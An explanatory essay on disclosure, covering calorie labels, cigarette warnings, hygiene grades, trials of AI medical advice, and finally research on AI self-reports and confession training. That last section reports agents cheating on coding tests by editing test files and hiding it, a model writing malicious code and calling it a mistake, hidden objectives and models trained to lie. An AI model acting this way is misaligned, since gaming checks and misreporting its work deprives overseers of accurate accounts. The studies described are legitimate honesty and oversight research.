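Calorie labels seem to change what people choose, but only slightly. The latest review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025). It combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants and found that labels would lead people to choose 11 fewer calories (plausible range 6 to 15) in a 600-calorie meal, a reduction of 1.8%. People may also eat about 35 fewer calories, but that estimate is much less certain because most of the studies behind it were short and done in laboratories.

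The English survey found no fall in calories bought, but its confidence interval runs from 27 fewer calories to 50 more. That range includes the Cochrane review's estimate of 11 fewer calories, so the two results do not contradict each other.

*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchases recorded by a panel of about 7,500 people. Large chains had also put labels on their menus in Scotland and Wales, where the law did not apply, so the researchers used only smaller outlets there as the comparison group. They estimated that people in England bought 96 fewer calories a week away from home than they would have without the law, but the confidence interval ran from 471 fewer to 280 more, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

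Food prepared away from home provides about 300 calories per person per day in the UK, or 2,100 a week. A fall of 1.8% would be about 38 calories a week, far too small for this study to detect, but its results suggest that a large fall is unlikely.

Nobody has measured the law's effect on obesity directly. Kalbus and colleagues cite a simulation that predicted the law would reduce obesity by 0.31% over 20 years. But the simulation assumed that labels cut 47 calories from each meal, more than four times the Cochrane estimate.

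### Pictures on cigarette packs

Before 2016, researchers knew that pictorial warnings attracted attention and made smokers more likely to intend to quit, but not whether they affected smoking. Brewer, Hall and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in North Carolina and California (*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, 2016). The American College of Cardiology's *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings and Smoking Behavior* (2016) reports that 2,149 smokers enrolled and 88% completed the trial.

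*Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, which used data from the same trial, reports that smokers brought in their own cigarettes once a week for four weeks. The researchers put pictorial warnings on the top half of the front and back of some smokers' packs, and text-only warnings on the side of the others'. The smokers also completed a survey each week.

According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pictures speak louder than words*, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had quit. Quitting meant not having smoked for at least the last seven days of the trial, according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer.

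The evidence is stronger for attempts to quit than for quitting successfully. With a little over 1,000 smokers in each group, a trial has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true difference of 1.9 points. When a trial with such low power finds a significant difference, chance has often exaggerated its size. The pictorial warnings were also larger and more prominent than the text, so the pictures themselves may not explain the whole effect.

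Results were less encouraging in a later trial of daily smokers who were not ready to quit, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021). Over three months, graphic warnings made cigarettes less appealing and led smokers to think more about quitting, but did not affect how many quit or how much they smoked. Such warnings may therefore prompt people who are already close to quitting, or their effect may wear off. The two trials differed in participants and length, so comparing them cannot settle which explanation is right.

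### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded by requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window from January 1998, but each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule. The share of restaurants in cities that required display rose from less than 5% in the first quarter of 1998 to 80% by the end of the year.

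Jin and Leslie used this staggered introduction to study the grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Before the rule, revenue had not varied with hygiene scores. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so they looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and reported a 20% fall.

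Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that in 61% of the debates they identified, officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in Los Angeles. While planning a randomised trial in the Seattle area, the researchers had realised that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there.

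A large salmonella outbreak struck southern California before Los Angeles County's restaurant grading rule took effect, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
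| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a *placebo test*, applying the same analysis to places where nothing had changed. They found about the same "effect" in the rest of southern California as in Los Angeles. The staggered introduction of the rule did little to prevent this error. Most large cities adopted the rule within a year, so the analysis largely compared Los Angeles in 1998 and 1999 with earlier years.

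Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, under the same title, that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for example if restaurant chains cleaned all their kitchens in the region. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that cases were falling before the rule existed and that in 1998 they fell by 41% in Orange County compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

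The criticism leaves the health benefit unproven, but grading may still reduce illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better study designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that restaurants responded to the grades still stands.

### When the discloser changes

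A grade card can protect diners who never look at it. Suppose a restaurant takes in £400,000 a year and would lose £20,000 (5%) of that if its grade fell from A to B. If £12,000 of the lost revenue would have been profit, the owner gains by spending up to £12,000 a year to keep the kitchen clean enough for an A. Every customer then eats from the cleaner kitchen. Like fair terms in a software licence, this protection depends on enough customers paying attention to the grade, or on the owner thinking that they do.

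*Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp, a review website, reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants led to a further 9% fall, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get another. That may be because the owners cleaned their kitchens, but scores also depend on the inspector. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research showing that New York's inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable.

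Calorie labels may also have changed English menus. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. After the labelling law, the average item had 9 fewer calories (2%) and the average burger had 103 fewer. The chains had mostly replaced higher-calorie items with lower-calorie ones, and the calorie content of the items they kept did not change significantly.

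A customer who ignored the labels but ordered two average items would get 18 fewer calories, more than the 11-calorie reduction that the Cochrane review attributes to labels. However, Essman and colleagues had no sales figures, so they counted popular dishes the same as dishes nobody ordered. They also had no comparison group, and the chains may have changed their menus for other reasons. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers contrasted the labels with the UK's tax on soft drinks, which led manufacturers to reduce the sugar in their recipes. Such a tax gives manufacturers a reason to change their recipes even if no customer notices it.

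Many studies cannot detect whether disclosure changes the behaviour of those who disclose. If researchers randomly give some of a restaurant's customers a menu with calories and others a menu without, both groups still choose from the same dishes. Kalbus and colleagues collected calorie values only once, so their study would also have missed changes to recipes. To measure such changes, researchers need to compare places with and without the disclosure rule and record what businesses sell before and after it. They should also look for harm, since the advisers in the coin-jar experiment gave worse advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest.

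### What the successes share

In all four cases, the best evidence now suggests that information changed behaviour less than people had hoped. The estimated effect of calorie labels fell from 47 calories a meal to 11, and the fall in illness attributed to hygiene grades may have been mostly due to the end of an outbreak.

The best evidence that a disclosure changed what recipients did comes from calorie labels and cigarette warnings. Both appear when people are about to eat or smoke, and people can respond immediately by ordering a smaller meal or leaving the cigarette in the pack. A genetic result usually arrives once, and the recipient may then have to exercise or eat differently for years. Hygiene grades also appear when diners are choosing where to eat, and the revenue figures suggest that diners used them. Another advantage of the grades was that restaurants could improve them by cleaning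 their kitchens.

Four cases are too few to show that timing made the difference, and the smokers studied by Strong and colleagues saw their warnings every day without quitting. Researchers could test timing by giving everyone the same information but randomly varying when they get it. For example, a canteen could e-mail calorie counts to some customers the night before and show them to others at the counter, then compare what each group buys.

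## Correct answers from AI assistants that people do not use

People often fail to use what an AI assistant tells them, even when it is correct and arrives just as they are deciding what to do. Someone who asks about a painful leg, for example, wants the information and is looking at the screen when it appears, unlike someone who receives a licence agreement or a letter from the council.

People sometimes don't use a correct answer because it doesn't tell them what to do. An assistant may tell a mother who asks about her toddler's fever that most fevers are harmless but some need urgent treatment. This is true, but she still doesn't know whether her child's fever is one of the harmless ones, whether she should ring a doctor, or how soon.

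### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

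The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each received one or two scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They had to choose a service and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 responses.

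When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

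The researchers then searched the conversations to find where the correct information had been lost.

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully reply.

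The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

Some participants never received a correct answer. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

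The trial is better evidence about naming conditions than about choosing care. The models alone picked the right service only slightly more than half the time, so participants who ignored their advice were not always wrong. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and did not feel the pain or fear of a real one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher alone, but the results would still depend on what users typed and what they took from the answer.

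In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a patient's description of symptoms and asked whether the symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. The participants, who did not have to type anything in, then saw either ChatGPT's answer to the full description or the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

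Missing symptoms therefore can't be the only problem. In separate interviews, some people who used one of the two systems felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some criticised generic responses. But Ada's advice may have been more accurate on these cases, so the trial doesn't show how much the presentation of the advice mattered.

### Professionals with AI advice

Even doctors gained little from AI advice in early studies. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which AI assistance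 did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, although the AI did better than they did.

Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2025 trial in which Goh and colleagues found that doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

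In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first on their own and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of this gain may have come from having a second try, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

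The form of the answer also seems to affect how much it helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help. The improvements with the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

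GPT-4's list of diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, as often as its reasoned answer did, so the radiologists who saw the list had the correct information just as often but used it less. However, the right diagnosis came first on the list in only 65% of cases, which may explain part of the difference. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage, but that comparison leaves out many of the cases in which AI advice could have made the most difference.

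### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

A doctor may ignore the AI when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. An average improvement can hide both mistakes, and a change that reduces one may increase the other.

Chanda and colleagues found that when a doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the doctor switched to CORA's 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer.

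| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA was right, and the doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the doctor was right, and did not switch | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors found an answer's citations convincing, they made better use of good advice but were much worse at resisting bad advice. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. The second row is also based on only 48 decisions.

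If the citations did cause these differences, though, making every citation look convincing would raise the first rate by 43 percentage points and lower the second by 57. Doctors would then give more correct answers overall if cases where only the AI was right outnumbered cases where only the doctor was right by more than 4 to 3. In this study the ratio was 171 to 48, so doctors would have gained. Specialists who seldom make mistakes could lose from the same change if their AI often makes them. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

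Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly, respectively.

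*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were unlikely to adopt a model's conclusions in high-risk cases unless they could see the justification, so giving reasons may help get correct advice used. It is less clear whether reasons also protect doctors from bad advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, but at least 63% of the time when it came first on a list of five. This comparison is rough because the reasoned answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

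### Notices, uncertainty and labels

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. The line is true, but it can't help users tell which answer to doubt, and they will probably stop noticing it as they get used to it.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this line with fuller warnings. The 500 participants, all American adults, read the same five health conversations. One group saw only the standard line. The others first went through a series of cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But participants who saw the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97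 for the standard line).

The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the standard line has any effect. It also didn't record whether people used chatbots differently afterwards. Lower trust would help if people checked more of the wrong answers, but it would do harm if they also stopped acting on the right ones.

A statement of uncertainty is more informative when it concerns a particular answer. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which telling users how confident a system was helped them judge when to trust it and reduced over-reliance. Highlighting uncertain phrases had a similar benefit in other studies they cite, though the effects varied between tasks and users. These studies mainly address the danger of following bad advice, but adding "I may be wrong" to a correct answer could also give the user a reason to ignore it. "I can't tell a sprain from a fracture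 without an X-ray" is more useful because the user learns what is uncertain and how to resolve it.

Another kind of notice discloses that an AI wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

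The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no detectable difference, changing the effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (plausible range −1.73 to +1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. The experiment did not measure what people did afterwards.

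A plain "AI-generated" label might have a different effect from one that calls the AI an expert. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, the label made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use its advice. Ignoring such a label can be reasonable, because people can't tell whether an argument is sound just by knowing who wrote it.

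### What a correctness score misses

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts and have one right answer. Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of participants using it succeeded at the corresponding task.

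Simulated patients did not reproduce the human participants' results. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its scores on the different scenarios showed no relationship to theirs. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms more fully than a person would and reads the whole reply.

Simulations can still reveal faults that a test of chatbots' first answers would miss. In *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as vaginal bleeding during pregnancy. They withdrew their advice when the simulated user downplayed the symptoms, for example by calling the bleeding "literally just a tiny amount", even though the user had added no medically important information.

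A test with real users should record the following:

1. Which of the relevant facts the user gave the assistant.
2. Whether the answer was right for those facts, and for the whole case.
3. What the user would have done before reading it, and what they decided afterwards.
4. Whether the user could state the act, the deadline and the sign that should change the plan.
5. What they then did, if the researchers can observe it safely.
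6. How often users rejected good advice and how often they followed bad advice, as separate figures.
7. How a similar group did with their usual sources.

A developer could use records of each step to find which one to repair. In the Oxford trial, the models knew a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Relative to the step before, the success rate was therefore roughly 72% for the conversation and 50% for the user's final choice. Perfect medical knowledge would multiply the share of final answers with a relevant condition by only 1.05. If conversations produced a relevant condition as reliably as the models did alone, that share would be 1.38 times as high, and if every user then kept the condition, the higher share would double. These figures are approximate, since some participants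 may have thought of a condition without the chatbot's help.

### Rewriting an answer

Suppose that a woman in England tells an assistant that her left calf has been swollen, warm and painful since yesterday, and that she flew home from Singapore three days ago. The assistant might reply:

> Pain and swelling in one calf can have several causes, including a muscle strain, a blood clot, a skin infection, a cyst behind the knee or fluid retention. Some can be serious. I am not a doctor, so you may want to speak to a healthcare professional if you are concerned.

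Nothing in this answer is false. But it gives a blood clot no more weight than a strained muscle, although the flight makes a clot more likely, and it asks her to judge for herself whether to be concerned. A better answer would be:

> Ring your GP surgery now and ask for an urgent appointment to get your leg checked today. If you can't get one, ring 111. One calf is swollen, warm and painful soon after a long flight, so you may have a blood clot. It could also be a pulled muscle, but you can't rule out a clot at home. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, now or later, ring 999 immediately, because a clot may have reached your lungs.

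The new answer starts with what the woman should do and by when, since specific instructions are more likely to produce action than a general caution. It connects the danger to facts she gave, so she can see why it applies to her. It mentions only two of the five causes because the others would not change what she should do today. The last sentence says that shortness of breath should change the plan, and asks her to consider whether she has it now, in case she didn't think to mention it.

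The assistant can write this only if it knows about the flight and which country the woman is in. In one Oxford conversation, a chatbot recommended both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. If the woman had mentioned only a sore calf, the assistant would have needed to ask whether it was swollen and whether she had travelled recently. According to *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people may not know which facts to volunteer when looking for the cause of a symptom, and they valued being asked, even if it delayed the answer by several turns. In a possible emergency, though, the assistant should give the urgent instruction before asking anything else.

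*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a randomised trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, is recruiting participants to compare a structured chatbot with a standard one. The researchers hope the structured chatbot will help people describe their symptoms more fully and misread its advice less often.

### The case against telling people what to do

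The rewritten answer leaves the user at least as free as the list of five causes does, because she can still refuse it, and it gives her more to decide with. Some people will object that an assistant should inform users and let them decide, since an adult may have good reasons to wait until tomorrow that the assistant may not know about, such as a child she can't leave alone. This objection is much stronger for choices that depend on what someone values. If a man asks whether to have a knee operation or live with the pain, the assistant should describe the options and their likely results before recommending anything.

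A harder objection to answer is that clear instructions do more harm when they are wrong. If every participant in the Oxford trial had followed the models' choice of service, only about 56% would have chosen correctly. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a 2026 test in which OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that such failure rates depend partly on the format of a test's questions, so the tool may do better or worse with real users. Even so, someone firmly told to rest until Monday might be less likely to ring a doctor than someone left worried by a vague answer.

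An assistant can reduce this danger by being firmer when it advises seeking help than when it advises staying at home. By the cost–loss rule, the chance of catching a blood clot justifies the risk of an unnecessary call to 111, although millions of such calls would overload the service. An assistant should need stronger evidence before it reassures someone, and should say when to check again and which signs would mean the reassurance was wrong. The participant told by the chatbot to lie down in a dark room would have had another chance to get help if it had added, "If the headache came on suddenly and is the worst you have ever had, ring 999 now."

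## When an AI system reports its own misconduct

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a swollen leg sees the answer but not how it was produced, so she can't tell whether the assistant made up a fact or ignored an instruction. The problem is worse with AI *agents*, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code, and may leave the user with little more than a message that the work is done. Developers can ask an AI system for a *self-report*, its own account of what it did and whether it followed its instructions. A self-report that admits a fault is a confession, though the word doesn't imply anything about whether the system feels guilt.

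### What agents leave out

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI agents 20 small coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker had to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent could pass all five tests only by breaking the specification or altering the test file, which its instructions forbade.

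Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of cases, although their reasoning (the text a model writes before it answers) identified it in 95%. Failure to notice the conflict therefore explains few of the missing disclosures.

Agents can also give false accounts of their actions to the people they affect. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* describes safety tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project. It then told people this had been an innocent mistake. The testers had set it to carry out cyberattacks, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

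### How confession training works

OpenAI tried to make such admissions more reliable by rewarding them. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, by Joglekar and colleagues, describes the method, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's answers a score, called a reward, and gradually makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well.

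1. The model gives its main answer, which earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message asks for a separate report on that answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A second model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, so truthfully admitting a broken instruction raises the score.
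4. This score affects only the report. Nothing the model confesses can raise or lower the reward for the main answer.

According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on its ordinary tasks the rest.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could have persuaded a careless grader that the counts were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word-count requirement.

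The researchers expected honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward, because a true account is easier to support with evidence than an invented one. They tested this by having a weak, easily fooled model score both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the scorer's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model being trained confessed to nearly all its violations. The researchers did not repeat this experiment without confession training, so the confessions might have improved anyway.

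### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating and making things up. Averaged across these tests, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time.

OpenAI describes the 4.4% figure as the probability that the model both breaks an instruction and fails to confess it, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. It is easily confused with the share of violations that went unconfessed, which can be much higher. Out of 1,000 answers, 44 would contain an unconfessed violation. That would be about 9% of all violations if 500 of the answers broke an instruction, but 44% if only 100 did. The figure also doesn't measure how often unconfessed violations occur in everyday use, where fewer tasks encourage cheating.

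Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. If a model gives a wrong date for a treaty and has no information that contradicts it, it will probably report that it answered accurately, so users cannot rely on a clean report as a fact-check.

A confession makes misconduct visible but does not prevent it. If an agent reports that it has deleted a customer's records, the records are already gone. A report is more useful if it arrives while someone can still act, for example before a user sends a letter with the wrong word counts.

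### Whether training makes self-reports more honest

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and then admitted this when asked. They then gave the model longer tasks, each with an objective it had to conceal. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more.

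Without the training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. With it, the model nearly always admitted to one, and its false admission rate was at most 1%. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the trained model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before. It also admitted to objectives it had failed to achieve, so a reviewer would still need to check what it had done.

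A drawback of the training was that the model followed the developer's instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them, 61% of the time instead of 72%. This may have made it easier to extract confessions, because one of the developer's instructions was to keep the objective secret.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied five situations in which models gave dishonest answers, including one in which a model had been trained to follow coded instructions and deny doing so. Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Calculating these percentages requires knowing what the model believes, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that models trained to lie for experiments often don't verifiably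 believe the opposite of what they say.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, concludes that honesty training can carry over to new situations, but only if it covers cases where the model would otherwise have lied. Results from Li and colleagues support this. When they trained the model only on the admissions, and not on giving the false answers first, most of the benefit disappeared.

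Marks is less convinced that OpenAI's method made its model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its reports before or after the training. He suspects that it learned to write more thorough reports. The researchers accept that this is possible but do not rule out a gain in honesty. They could settle the question by repeating the training with a model that initially lies in its confessions. Greater thoroughness would still help reviewers, but it would be weaker evidence than greater honesty that the method would work on a model that was hiding something.

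Even a model that reports its failures well may stop doing so after further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a version that already admitted many of its failures and rewarding it only for solving the puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Small rounding differences in the computer's calculations were enough to change how often a model admitted failure. The effect may be smaller in the largest commercial models, but developers should still measure admissions again after each round of training.

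### Predicting misconduct and reporting it afterwards

A developer might prefer to ask a model in advance whether it would cheat. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own conduct with what they did in nine sets of tests, including tests of lying and misuse of tools. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the situations perfectly and 0 that they were useless. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the models did just as well (0.28) when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, so they seemed to know little about themselves beyond what they knew about AI agents in general.

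Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Ozer and Nti found a similar gap between what GPT-5.6 said and what it did, since it never chose a shortcut when they asked it about hypothetical dilemmas.

A model reporting on its past conduct can often reread a record of what it wrote and which files it changed, but it has to estimate how it would behave in a situation it has not yet faced. Blandfort and Pawar's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a prediction such as "I would never edit the tests", but weak evidence against a report such as "I edited the tests".

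A record doesn't always show why a model did something, though. In some experiments in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), models learned from examples that a star marked the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They then chose starred wrong answers and justified them without mentioning the star. They may have been unable to detect its influence.

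Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The two questions also differed in format, so the change from "you" to "the AI" may not explain the whole gap. A developer can rely less on self-reports by having another model review the same transcript and a log of the agent's actions.

### The cost of reading the reports

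Hopkins and colleagues point out that detecting lies helps only if operators have a way to correct what they find. Operators also need enough time to check the confessions. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 1% involve misconduct. If the agents confess in 90% of those runs and falsely confess in 2% of the others, operators would have 2,880 confessions to check each day, of which 1,980 would be false.

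| | Confession | No confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No misconduct | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The company receives 2,880 confessions a day, of which 31% are true. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 480 hours, or a full day's work for 60 people. The agents fail to confess 10% of their misconduct, but these unconfessed violations amount to 0.1% of all runs, which is the figure comparable to OpenAI's 4.4%.

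Reviewers spend most of their time on false confessions. Halving the false confession rate to 1% would cut the work to 315 hours and raise the share of confessions that are true to 48%. Raising the share of violations that the system confesses from 90% to 95% would reveal another 50 violations and add only about eight hours of work.

The 100 unconfessed violations are much harder to find. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the other runs at random would expect to find only one. The company would do better to review runs in which an agent could have done serious damage, such as those where it had access to customers' money.

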